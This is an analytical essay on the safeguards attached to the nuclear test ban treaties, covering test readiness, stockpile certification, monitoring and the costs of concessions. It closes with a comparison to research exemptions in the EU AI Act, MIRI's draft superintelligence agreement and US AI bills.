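In January 1976 President Ford changed the safeguard to require only "the basic capability to resume nuclear testing in the atmosphere", should national security require it. He dropped the word "promptly" and the chiefs' reference to the Soviet Union breaking the treaty. The Congressional Research Service gives three reasons: underground tests had taught the laboratories much of what they wanted to know, the public would probably have objected to atmospheric tests, and readiness was expensive. The new wording matched a decision the agencies had made more than six years earlier.

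Congress ended the promise in 1993 by barring the use of money from any act, in any fiscal year, to maintain the capability to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The House and Senate negotiators explained that the United States no longer needed that capability.

They had good reason to say so, since the Soviet Union no longer existed and the laboratories had managed without atmospheric tests for three decades. But the funding cuts came in 1969, when the Soviet Union was as much a rival as before, so a senator who voted for the LTBT because of this safeguard got about six years of what he had been promised.

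### How long a test in Nevada would take

The United States conducted 928 of its nuclear tests at its site in Nevada. Since 1992, readiness has meant being able to resume underground testing there. Officials measure readiness by lead time, the period between a president's decision to test and the explosion.

| Year | Who set or stated the target | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | President Clinton, in a directive | 2 to 3 years |
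| 2003 | The Senate, in its version of a defence bill passed by 98 to 1 | 18 months |
| 2009 | A congressional commission, describing national policy | 24 months |
| 2022 | President Biden, in a memorandum | 36 months |

Biden's target covers only a simple test, with limited instruments, of a warhead from the existing stockpile. It also assumes that the government will overcome current legal and regulatory obstacles.

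Steeves interviewed testing specialists, many of them retired, and found that much of what a test requires is gone. At the peak, about 4,000 people at Los Alamos contributed to tests and 7,000 worked at the Nevada site. For each test they lowered a nuclear device and a custom-built rack of instruments into a deep hole, then filled the hole with layers of sand, gravel and sealing plugs to trap the radioactive gas. Nevada still has 33 pre-drilled holes, which are usable if they remain open and stable. But the large crane was sent for salvage. The special gas-blocking cables have lain in the desert for almost thirty years, and nobody makes replacements. The population of greater Las Vegas has also tripled since the last test, to 2.1 million.

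Two former test experts told Steeves that a return to testing could take five to ten years. This is an informed guess by people who would like the government to preserve their skills. Steeves notes that the weapons agencies had not formally tried to produce a better estimate.

A 2012 National Academies study found instead that complying with environmental, health and safety rules would take longer than restoring the equipment. If that is right, a president could test much sooner by declaring a national emergency, which allows the president to waive those rules. But waiving them would expose workers and nearby residents to more risk, and the test would still need a crane and a trained crew.

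The lead time also depends on the purpose of the test. A bomber could, with little preparation, drop a weapon over the open ocean as a show of resolve, but the United States would have to break or leave the LTBT to do it. The laboratories would need far more instruments, and possibly a new hole, to prove a new design. A single official figure is therefore a poor guide to whether the country could carry out the test a future president wanted.

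The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories, has not given test readiness its own budget since fiscal year 2010. It relies instead on people practising related skills in other programmes. By August 2025 the United States had conducted 34 subcritical experiments since the halt in testing, and NNSA wants to reach three a year by the end of the decade. For fiscal year 2026 it requested $4.2 billion for the research account that covers much of this work, an increase of $1.1 billion. A section of the U.S. Code, *Nuclear weapons stockpile stewardship, management, and responsiveness plan*, requires NNSA to cover test readiness in a plan it updates every year.

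Under this arrangement, the programme stays ready to test where the skills and equipment have another use. Subcritical experiments help to maintain warheads, and they keep the scientists who take the measurements in practice. The programme did not keep a crane that could lower a bomb down a shaft, because none of its other work required one.

### Yearly certification and the way out

Under safeguard F, a president would be prepared to leave the CTBT if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy could no longer certify a critical type of warhead. Clinton's 1995 version referred to confidence in a weapon's "safety and reliability". In 1997 he changed this to "safety or reliability", making clear that losing confidence in either would be enough.

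The conditions proposed in 1999 would also have defined doubts about the stockpile as "extraordinary events" under the supreme interests clause, so that a president would not have to argue the point with other countries during a crisis.

When Clinton announced the safeguards, he also ordered a yearly report and certification, according to the International Information Programs' *Fact Sheet*. The order did not depend on the treaty, and Congress made yearly assessments a legal requirement in 2002. Steeves counts 24 yearly letters from each laboratory between 1996 and early 2020, and in every one the laboratory reported that no test was necessary. Officials could notify the president and Congress of an urgent defect at once, without waiting for the next letter.

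No letter has ever contained a request for a test, so nobody knows how a president would respond to one. The treaty would not slow the response much. It requires six months' notice of withdrawal, but under the American interpretation a member may prepare for a test before withdrawing. If preparations took 36 months, a president could give notice after 30 and still test as soon as they were finished.

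### What became of the monitoring promise

Successive governments have spent money on the better monitoring that the chiefs asked for in 1963. By 2009 Congress was funding the Energy Department and, through a classified budget, the Air Force to detect nuclear explosions. But the Congressional Research Service found serious weaknesses in the staff and equipment for this work.

The Global Seismic Network, an open system of 152 stations, helped the United States tell explosions from earthquakes when it could not otherwise have done so. One of the network's two main types of seismometer had been out of production for ten years, and the other's failure rate had tripled. A 2004 report found that the pool of scientists trained to work on such instruments had "dwindled to nearly zero". Erratic funding had disrupted graduate students' training. A Pentagon advisory panel also found a shortage of intelligence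 analysts with experience of nuclear weapons.

Work on detection continues, and on 30 September NNSA carried out a conventional explosion in a Nevada tunnel as part of it (NNSA 2026). Such experiments may also help with test readiness, since Steeves lists two earlier series in Nevada, from 2011 to 2019, among the exercises that kept up scientists' testing skills.

The United States has accused China of testing a weapon in June 2020, and better instruments have not settled whether it did. In remarks published as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, said that the treaty's monitoring network works better than its negotiators expected but that the available data on this event are inconclusive. Kimball campaigns for the treaty, but his assessment does not help his case, because he concedes that very small explosions could escape detection.

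If the treaty were in force, its members could ask for a short-notice inspection of the site. The United States cannot give itself that right through a safeguard, even by spending more on seismometers. Evidence from an inspection would best resolve the US accusation, but the United States has helped to prevent one by staying out of the treaty.

### Why vague promises are hard to check

In 2009, after President Obama promised to seek approval of the CTBT, the Congressional Research Service examined whether governments had kept the earlier safeguards. It found that the treaty's supporters and opponents disagreed about this mainly because the safeguards gave few details about how to carry them out, so nobody could measure progress.

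Supporters pointed to the billions spent on stewardship and to 13 yearly assessments that the stockpile was sound. Opponents quoted Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who said the country was suffering "a serious brain drain" of weapons designers and technicians. Both could be right, because Clinton had promised laboratories that would attract, keep and employ scientists but never said how many, or with what experience. A congressional commission reported in the same year that recent funding for the safeguards had been inadequate.

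The Congressional Research Service suggested adding specific measures to each safeguard, including these:

- The heads of the laboratories, the Nevada site and the warhead factories would testify to Congress every year about progress and problems, together with people who held other views.
- Testers would hold a yearly rehearsal, in which they prepared a shaft, lowered instruments and a dummy device into it, and sealed it. Barry Hannah, who had chaired the group overseeing the W76 refurbishment, proposed this.
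- The laboratories would compete every five years to design simpler warheads, an idea from the physicist Richard Garwin. The factories could then build fewer than a dozen of each, for practice and not for deployment.
- A president who wanted to leave the treaty would have to ask Congress to approve specific tests, to take place within the official lead time. Congress could refuse.

Someone would have to check that the safeguards were carried out. This might be too much for a congressional committee, because the measures would involve several departments and some secret programmes. The Congressional Research Service therefore raised the possibility of a permanent monitoring office, either inside Congress's audit agency or at a scientific body such as JASON.

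Choosing what to measure is harder. A target such as the capacity to build 100 warheads a year is easy to check, but the right number depends on how many weapons the country decides to keep. Research has no natural end point, and scientists cannot schedule discoveries.

A guaranteed budget that rises with inflation would not adjust to changing needs, although it looks simpler. The need for atmospheric readiness changed, and a fixed budget would have kept funding Johnston Atoll long after anyone wanted to test there. If Congress adjusted the budget every time needs changed, it would no longer serve as a fixed standard. An unexpected defect in one warhead could also use up money meant for other work. Most importantly, spending does not measure a programme's results, so a $4.2 billion research account does not show whether anyone could conduct a test in 36 months.

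Hannah's rehearsal is the best of these measures for readiness, because it would directly expose missing cables and inexperienced crews. It also carries a diplomatic risk that the Congressional Research Service did not discuss. A rehearsal could look much like preparation for a real test in satellite images, and other countries might respond by preparing tests of their own.

The proposed vote on withdrawal would reassure those who feared that a president might leave the treaty for political reasons. But it would further worry senators who shared Kissinger's doubt that a president would ever withdraw, because Congress could now block a withdrawal too.

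Specific promises are also harder to agree on. Helms accepted all six safeguards in 1999 without argument, and the Congressional Research Service expected future disputes to be over the measures to carry them out. A president who needs 67 votes therefore has a reason to keep the wording vague, though that makes it easier for later governments to let the promises lapse.

### Moves towards renewed testing since 2023

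Russia revoked its ratification of the CTBT in November 2023. It did not have to invoke the supreme interests clause, because the treaty was not in force. Russia remains a signatory, which puts it in the same position as the United States.

The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, called Russia's decision "cynical" but argued that signatories must still respect the treaty's object and purpose. The five recognised nuclear powers accepted in September 2016 that a nuclear test explosion would defeat that object and purpose. On this view, Russia and the United States could each lawfully test only after making clear that it no longer intended to join the treaty.

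When President Trump ordered nuclear testing in October 2025, he gave the job to the "Department of War," formerly called the Department of Defense, and said the process would begin immediately. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, conducts nuclear explosions.

The announcement followed Russian tests of the Burevestnik missile and the Poseidon underwater drone. Neither test was a nuclear explosion, so Lewis and Stein first thought Trump might mean testing missiles and other delivery systems. Vice President JD Vance then said the arsenal was known to work but that "you got to keep on top of it over time". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department would work with the Energy Department and was "moving out quickly". Neither made clear whether they meant nuclear explosions, but the Energy Secretary later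 said he did not mean explosions.

If Trump did want an explosion, he was asking for it to start immediately from a programme whose official lead time was three years. His stated reason also fell outside Clinton's safeguard F, which dealt only with the condition of the American stockpile. Trump cited foreign testing instead of a fault in American warheads, and the head of NNSA had said in August 2024 that there were "no technical reasons" to test. The supreme interests clause itself is broad enough to cover a rival's tests, and the chiefs in 1963 had made Soviet violation one of the two grounds for resuming tests.

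*Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes specialists who agreed that other countries would follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. The United States has the most to lose from this because it has conducted the most tests and has some of the best computer models. Some former Trump officials disagree. One argued in 2024 that the country should test new weapons to stay ahead of the Russian and Chinese arsenals combined, and another that NNSA should prepare to test at once so that the president could respond quickly to an adversary. Preparing does not commit a president to testing, so one could accept the second proposal and reject the first.

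By October 2026 the United States had still not set off a nuclear explosion, and it was trying diplomacy as well as threats. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to open their nuclear sites to each other. In 2005 campaigners had suggested that the nuclear powers take voluntary steps at their test sites to show that they were obeying the ban, but some governments had dismissed the idea as premature. Depending on which sites the two countries chose, visits could supply some of the evidence that the treaty's inspections would have provided.

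Pressure to test has continued from outside the government. Bolt (2026), in *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing*, reported in November that Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, wanted nuclear tests to see how well modern technology would withstand them. Certifying the stockpile does not answer that argument, which concerns the equipment around a nuclear explosion, not the warhead. Such a test would also be harder to arrange than the one in Biden's target. According to Steeves, testers usually set off the device in a tunnel or cavity beside the equipment they want to study, which costs more and needs more instruments than firing a stockpile warhead down an existing shaft.

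## Whether the concessions defeated the purpose of the bans

A government can undermine a test ban treaty by keeping its safeguards promises, if it has promised to continue what the treaty's supporters wanted to stop. Critics have said this about the 1963 package for decades, because Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support for a test ban by promising to continue testing underground.

Supporters of the LTBT wanted less fallout, a slower arms race, fewer new nuclear states and progress towards a ban on all tests. According to Kimball and Boese, Kennedy listed an end to radioactive contamination and a slower spread of nuclear weapons among the treaty's benefits on 26 July 1963, the day after the negotiators finished. The treaty commits its members to seek an end to all test explosions "for all time".

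The LTBT would have allowed underground tests even if Kennedy had not promised the Joint Chiefs a vigorous programme of them as a safeguard. His promise is therefore to blame only for tests that the United States would not otherwise have held, and for making the other tests harder to stop.

### Fallout

The treaty was most successful at reducing fallout. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), estimates that atmospheric tests gave the average person a dose of 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, the worst year, and less than 0.006 a year in the 1990s. UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation* (2008) puts the yearly dose from the tests at 0.005, compared with 2.4 from natural sources such as radon gas and cosmic rays.

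Even at its peak, fallout added only about 5 percent to the average natural dose of radiation. But a small dose to a large population can still kill many people. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

France and China did not sign the treaty, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The radiation dose from fallout still fell, because a few very large explosions had caused most of it. By UNSCEAR's count, 25 of the 543 atmospheric tests released nearly two thirds of the total energy, and the four years with the highest total yield all came before the treaty.

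Underground tests leaked too. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes the worst American case, the Baneberry test of December 1970, which opened a crack 315 feet long in the Nevada desert, sent radioactive dust 8,000 feet into the air and exposed 86 workers. Canada detected particles from it, although the treaty forbids tests that spread debris beyond the testing country's territory. Soviet tests also leaked across borders, and the American and Soviet governments had an informal understanding not to publicise such incidents.

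The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky said at a hearing in May 1973 that these leaks were not a significant health hazard and that worldwide fallout had still dropped dramatically (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *To Promote Negotiations for Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1973). Continued underground testing therefore undid little of this reduction.

### The number of tests

The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997) gives yearly counts from the yearbook of a Stockholm peace research institute. The few underwater tests appear under "atmosphere".

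| Year | US, atmosphere | US, underground | Soviet, atmosphere | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 |

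From 1953 to 1962 the United States averaged 27 tests a year and the Soviet Union 22. From 1964 to 1973 the averages were 39 and 17. The American average rose by almost half after the treaty, although the earlier period includes nearly three years when neither country tested.

The table also suggests that Kennedy's promise was not the main reason for the high American numbers. The United States had largely moved its testing underground before the treaty. It conducted 57 underground tests in 1962 and between 38 and 56 a year from 1964 to 1970. *United States Nuclear Tests July 1945 to 31 December 1992* (Norris and Cochran 1994) classes every American test after 4 November 1962 as underground, including the four that the table lists as atmospheric in 1963.

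The promise may have added some tests, since Gilpatric thought the 1963 plan somewhat low. But by 1971 the United States was down to 24 tests a year, although the safeguard had not changed.

The underground tests were also much smaller on average. Norris and Cochran estimate that all American tests released about 180 megatons, of which 141 came from the 215 tests in the atmosphere or under water.

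Senators could not follow the testing closely because the government kept many tests secret. At the 1973 hearing, Senator Edward Kennedy said the United States had tested underground at least 249 times since the treaty and the Soviet Union at least 77 times. The Acronym Institute's table lists 365 American and 157 Soviet tests for 1964 to 1972 alone. The American government did not reveal 204 of its secret tests until December 1993.

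### What the underground tests produced

In 1963 nobody knew how much the laboratories could learn from testing underground, but they went on to learn a great deal. In a 1971 account quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Carl Walske said the tests since 1963 had made possible the Poseidon submarine missile and the land-based Minuteman III, each of which carried several warheads that could strike separate targets. Without the tests, he said, the country would have had weapons "which at best could be a fraction as effective" against defended targets. He also credited the tests with making an effective missile defence possible. Edward Teller had told senators that such a defence would need atmospheric tests.

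Walske spoke for a department that wanted to keep testing, so he had a reason to praise the results. But those results would disappoint anyone who had hoped the LTBT would slow the arms race. Edward Kennedy told the 1973 hearing that American warheads ready for delivery had risen from 1,830 to 5,900 in ten years, and Soviet ones from 210 to 2,200. He put the cost of American testing over the decade at more than $2.7 billion.

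Very few of the tests served to keep old weapons working. For a 1971 report, reprinted in the Congressional Record, Senate staff asked the Defense Department when it had needed a nuclear test to help correct a fault in a stockpiled warhead. The department listed five principal cases since the mid-1950s. The other tests were mainly for developing new weapons and studying the effects of explosions, so the first safeguard protected the very activity that the two countries would have had to give up to slow the arms race.

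It is less certain how much a total ban would have slowed the arms race. Panofsky supported one but told senators that its technical effect on the race would be minimal. He argued that a warhead's accuracy matters more than its explosive power for destroying a protected target, and that engineers can improve accuracy without nuclear tests.

Panofsky and Walske seem to disagree because they were describing different periods. Walske was looking back on the 1960s, when designers still had to test compact warheads for the new missiles, while Panofsky was looking ahead from 1973, when he considered the technology mature. A total ban would therefore have restrained the United States most in the first few years after 1963. By 1973 it might have restrained the Soviet Union more, since Panofsky thought a ban could make it extremely difficult or impossible for the Soviets to build a missile with several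 independently aimed warheads. The Soviet Union deployed such missiles soon afterwards.

### New nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the end of that decade only six had openly tested one, but the LTBT probably contributed little to this. An American intelligence committee concluded in April 1964 that neither geology nor cost would stop a new nuclear state from testing underground. India, a party to the treaty, conducted its first nuclear test underground in May 1974.

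The United States would have faced this gap in the treaty even without the safeguards. But the promised tests weakened the American case against new nuclear states. At the disarmament talks in Geneva in March 1973, Sweden's delegate asked how two countries still conducting large series of tests could hope to persuade everyone else that nuclear weapons would not be to their advantage.

### Did the package delay a total ban?

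Thirty-three years passed between the LTBT and the CTBT, and critics blame much of the delay on the concessions made to ratify the first treaty. Kennedy promised money for tests and laboratories, which kept thousands of people in jobs that depended on testing. Later presidents had to ask those same people whether the country could safely stop testing.

The record contains good evidence of this. According to the National Security Archive, senior Pentagon officials in the Nixon years insisted that national security required testing. Under Carter, Air Force advisers wanted to keep testing partly to take advantage of "new systems design opportunities", and the laboratory directors' doubts helped to stall his negotiations. John Foster, who had opposed the LTBT as Livermore's director, was the Pentagon's head of research by 1973. He told the Senate hearing that the United States would still be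 unable to establish the origin of a significant number of seismic signals.

The government was also slow to pursue the one safeguard that would have made a total ban easier. The chiefs had asked for better monitoring in 1963, but the 1971 staff report found that funding for seismic research had been falling since 1969. Senator Clifford Case, a New Jersey Republican, said he had struggled to make the Defense Department admit how much the science had improved. By then, according to Edward Kennedy, seismologists could tell explosions from earthquakes down to about two kilotons in hard rock. Yet the United States still demanded seven inspections a year and had not formally reviewed that demand since 1963.

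These opponents of a total ban were active long before the safeguards, which weakens the charge. In January 1959 John McCone, who then ran the Atomic Energy Commission, was already urging the government to ban atmospheric tests but continue underground ones until it had solved the problem of verification. The laboratories were already interested in testing before the 1963 package kept them well funded.

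A second cause of the delay was the treaty's own success. Senator Edmund Muskie, who chaired the 1973 hearing, said that people had supported the LTBT because they could not escape the radiation in the air. He worried that by removing that fear, "we may have created an obstacle to further progress". The staff report found that testing had "virtually disappeared as a public issue". Public concern would have faded under any treaty that ended fallout but allowed underground tests, whether or not the chiefs had been promised safeguards.

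Defenders of the bargain reply that no treaty would have passed without it. They are probably right that the chiefs could have blocked the LTBT. A total ban was also out of reach in 1963. When the American delegation met Khrushchev on 15 July, he refused even one inspection, saying it would help spies. The Americans also telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, whose expertise any agreement on underground tests would need, but nobody answered.

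In 1958 U.S. Air Force analysts greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, which made it seem that a total ban would need many more inspections. Their work was so secret that no one discovered the error for years.

This reply justifies allowing underground tests, but it does not show that Kennedy had to promise so many or promise them indefinitely. He could have offered the chiefs a five-year programme with a review at the end, though nobody knows whether they would have accepted it.

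A total ban might have become possible in about 1971, when Moscow wanted one without inspections and many American scientists thought remote monitoring would be good enough. The two sides came close to agreeing on one in 1978. The laboratories and their allies therefore cannot have caused more than about 25 of the 33 years of delay, and the invasion of Afghanistan and President Reagan's opposition to a ban also contributed during those years. The safeguards themselves probably caused a small part of the delay, because the laboratories would have had powerful allies without them.

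### Stewardship and the halt since 1992

The comprehensive ban had a different outcome. The United States funded stockpile stewardship and stopped testing, even though the Senate rejected the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* dates the last American test to 23 September 1992.

Stewardship cannot have caused the halt, because Congress imposed the moratorium in 1992 and set up the programme a year later. The programme probably helped the halt last, because a president would have found it much harder to resist calls for a test without the laboratories' yearly reports that none was needed. As part of the 1995 package, it also gave weapons scientists well-funded work that did not depend on explosions, whereas the 1963 package had paid the laboratories to test.

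Panofsky told senators in 1973 that computer simulation and laser fusion would do much to keep the laboratories lively under a total ban. He also warned that new safeguards could use up the money saved by not testing, and stewardship later cost many times that amount.

Some supporters of a total ban hoped it would make every nuclear power slowly lose some confidence in its warheads, which stewardship was designed to prevent. Panofsky and the 1971 staff report both described this loss as a benefit. A country planning a surprise attack needs almost all of its weapons to work, but a country deterring one can tolerate some failures, so doubt would discourage attack more than it weakened deterrence. On this view, stewardship removed one of the ban's benefits. The argument is clever, but a government that distrusted its warheads might decide to test them or build more.

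The United States made the concessions without gaining the treaty's inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of the treaty's supporters fear that promising to maintain the weapons laboratories indefinitely makes it harder for the United States to ask other countries to give up nuclear weapons.

### India's objection

India made the strongest version of that complaint. It had been an early supporter of a test ban, and Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru proposed a "standstill agreement" on nuclear explosions in 1954. But in 1996 India refused to support the finished CTBT. Its ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, objected that the treaty banned explosions but let the nuclear powers improve their weapons by other means, and that those powers had not agreed to disarm by any date. Clinton's safeguards supported her argument, since he had publicly promised American senators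 a broad and continuing programme of weapons experiments.

The cautious American and French designs since the 1990s suggest that laboratory experiments allow only limited improvements to weapons. This is evidence against the claim that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty restrained nobody, but it does not answer the complaint that the treaty is unfair. When the treaty opened for signature, the United States had conducted 1,030 tests and India one, and a computer model is far more useful to a country that can check it against data from a thousand explosions.

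A second answer is that India was in effect asking for a stricter treaty that nobody could have verified or brought into force. Inspectors cannot see what a government is calculating on its computers, and the nuclear powers would not have signed a treaty that banned such work.

India's conduct also casts some doubt on its motives. It had wanted to develop laser fusion, one of the permitted methods, and it tested weapons in May 1998, though it has not tested since. This suggests that India objected partly because the rule put it at a disadvantage, but the rule is unequal whatever India's motives were.

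### Three questions to ask of a concession

These cases suggest a short test for any concession that a government offers in return for support:

1. Does it allow the very activity that causes the harm? The answer depends on which harm the treaty is for. Underground testing was a fairly safe concession for a treaty about fallout and a bad one for a treaty about the arms race.
2. Does it create defenders of that activity? Look at who receives the money and whether they would lose it if the activity stopped.
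3. Can it be reversed? A government can end a programme, but it cannot unlearn what the programme taught it. An expiry date helps, because then the defenders have to win a new decision to continue.

| Concession | Allows the harm? | Creates defenders? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground tests, 1963 | Little fallout, but continued weapons development | Yes, or at least keeps existing ones in business | The tests, after 29 years; the new weapons designs, no |
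| Better monitoring, 1963 | No | No, and it makes a stricter ban easier | Yes, too easily |
| Up to 15 final tests, 1992 | Yes, within a fixed limit | Hardly, with an end date in 1996 | Yes, it expired unused |
| Stewardship, 1995 | No explosions, but modest weapons improvements | Of the laboratories, though not of testing | The budget, with difficulty; the knowledge, no |

A concession can do badly on all three questions and still be worth making if the treaty would fail without it. In that case the government should try to limit the concession's size or duration before agreeing to it, as Congress did with the 15 tests.

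## Research exemptions in AI laws and treaty proposals

People who write limits on artificial intelligence have to decide, as test ban negotiators did, how much research to exempt. Research exemptions can matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a company that trains a new model as an experiment could also sell or use the model.

In the first stage of training a model, called pretraining, developers run huge amounts of text or other data through specialised chips and adjust billions of the model's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. Post-training then improves the model at particular tasks, such as following instructions. Developers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Running the finished model is called inference. A law that covers only released models does not restrict any training, and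 a limit on training does not apply to inference.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, mainly regulates AI that somebody sells or puts to use. Article 2 contains three exclusions that matter for research:

- Scientific research: the Act does not apply to AI that somebody develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
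- Work before release: developers may research, build and test a model without following the Act until they put it on the market or into service. Tests in real-world conditions do not qualify.
- Military and national security use: the Act does not cover AI that anyone, including a private contractor, uses exclusively for these purposes.

The word "sole" makes the first exclusion narrow, since a company that also plans to sell its research model cannot rely on it. The second exclusion is much broader and applies equally to commercial laboratories and universities.

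The strictest duties for general-purpose models begin at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. This gives the Commission some warning of large models before their release. However, the Act's preamble says that a model does not count as being on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others. A company could argue that this covers a model it uses only to help build the next one.

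The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, contained only the military exclusion. The member governments added exclusions for national security and research in their version in December 2022. Those additions resemble the test ban safeguards in one respect, since they came from parties whose consent the law required. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that would delay the rules for high-risk systems and widen real-world testing but would not narrow the research exclusions.

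### The training limits in MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns about human extinction from AI, published a much stricter proposal in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty and explained each article. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody could develop it safely. Scher and colleagues expect this might take decades.

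The draft limits training by the amount of computation:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no need to report it |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of a model older than the agreement | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They cite the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 as a precedent for a numerical cap. Their cap would be stricter, since companies had already carried out training runs above it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, because developers had released many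 of them for anyone to download, which would have made a ban on their use unenforceable. The separate limit on post-training is meant to stop people from greatly improving them.

A limit on hardware supports the limits on training. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so anyone using a single legal cluster to break the training limits would make slow progress.

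In the monitored range, a developer would have to submit all its training code and data before a training run. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list kept by the coalition's technical body. This makes the monitored range more useful for building applications than for research into new training methods, which researchers could try freely only below 10²² FLOP.

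The technical body could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considered safe. An exception could allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The United States and China could each veto it.

### The article on restricted research

Limits on computation become less effective as researchers find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what now takes 10²⁴, and abilities that today require training the draft bans could be reached without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

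Article VIII therefore restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI", or artificial superintelligence, or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

1. Training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.
2. Methods for training across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities, or for evading the computing limits.
3. Better ways to manufacture AI chips.
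4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A research division within the technical body would classify this work as either controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and made it available to the division for review. They would have to stop prohibited research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it.

The exemption covers research on specific applications that does not advance general abilities. The article lists drug discovery, medical diagnosis, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for particular tasks, and says governments should encourage such work.

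Some projects would be hard to classify. A team looking for new drugs might invent a better way to train any model. The article restricts training methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities, but the commentary says the prohibition would have to cover all research that might increase them. A researcher with a modest improvement could not tell from these passages whether the work was legal.

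Some safety research may also lack an exemption. Article VIII's list of permitted research does not include alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The possible exceptions to the training limits include safety evaluations, but developing a new way to train safer models goes beyond evaluation and can also make models more capable. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it also helped turn language models into popular products.

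The research division would settle such questions. It could change the definitions, subject to an American or Chinese veto. If delay posed a security risk, the technical body's director could change the boundary immediately, for up to thirty days.

### Checking on researchers

Under the draft, each government would create or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise those who broke the rules. The United States and China could interview scientists, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum.

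Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people work at the frontier. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and relevant hardware companies employ around a million. The draft concedes that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. The research ban is therefore harder to enforce than the limits on training, which rely on chips being scarce and expensive.

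There is no general exemption for armed forces or intelligence agencies. They could get less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues admit that this might make the agreement look unfair.

### What the draft leaves unsettled

Scher and colleagues say many of their numbers should be treated "only as guesses", because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They also say their definition of AI may be too broad and needs work to exclude harmless software such as spellcheckers. They leave the exact definition of an AI chip to a later annex.

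The draft leaves people largely free to run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption has since become weaker. Scher and colleagues warned that AI able to automate much of its own development would require more invasive controls, covering inference as well. By November 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was asking for a law to make developers wait before using new models to automate AI development. If governments adopted the draft now, companies could use existing models to continue some of the research that Article VIII bans.

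### American laws and bills

American states have mostly regulated what developers disclose. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's legislature passed a version of its law in June 2025 with an explicit research exemption, so that accredited universities did not count as large developers when doing academic research. California's law, by contrast, affects company research, because large developers must report on catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

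In Congress, a June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would exempt smaller developers from its main duties. According to Cybersecurity Dive, those duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would have to publish risk assessments and hire licensed auditors. Most university laboratories and start-ups would be exempt. Revenue is easy to check but a poor measure of danger, because a company can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it earns much.

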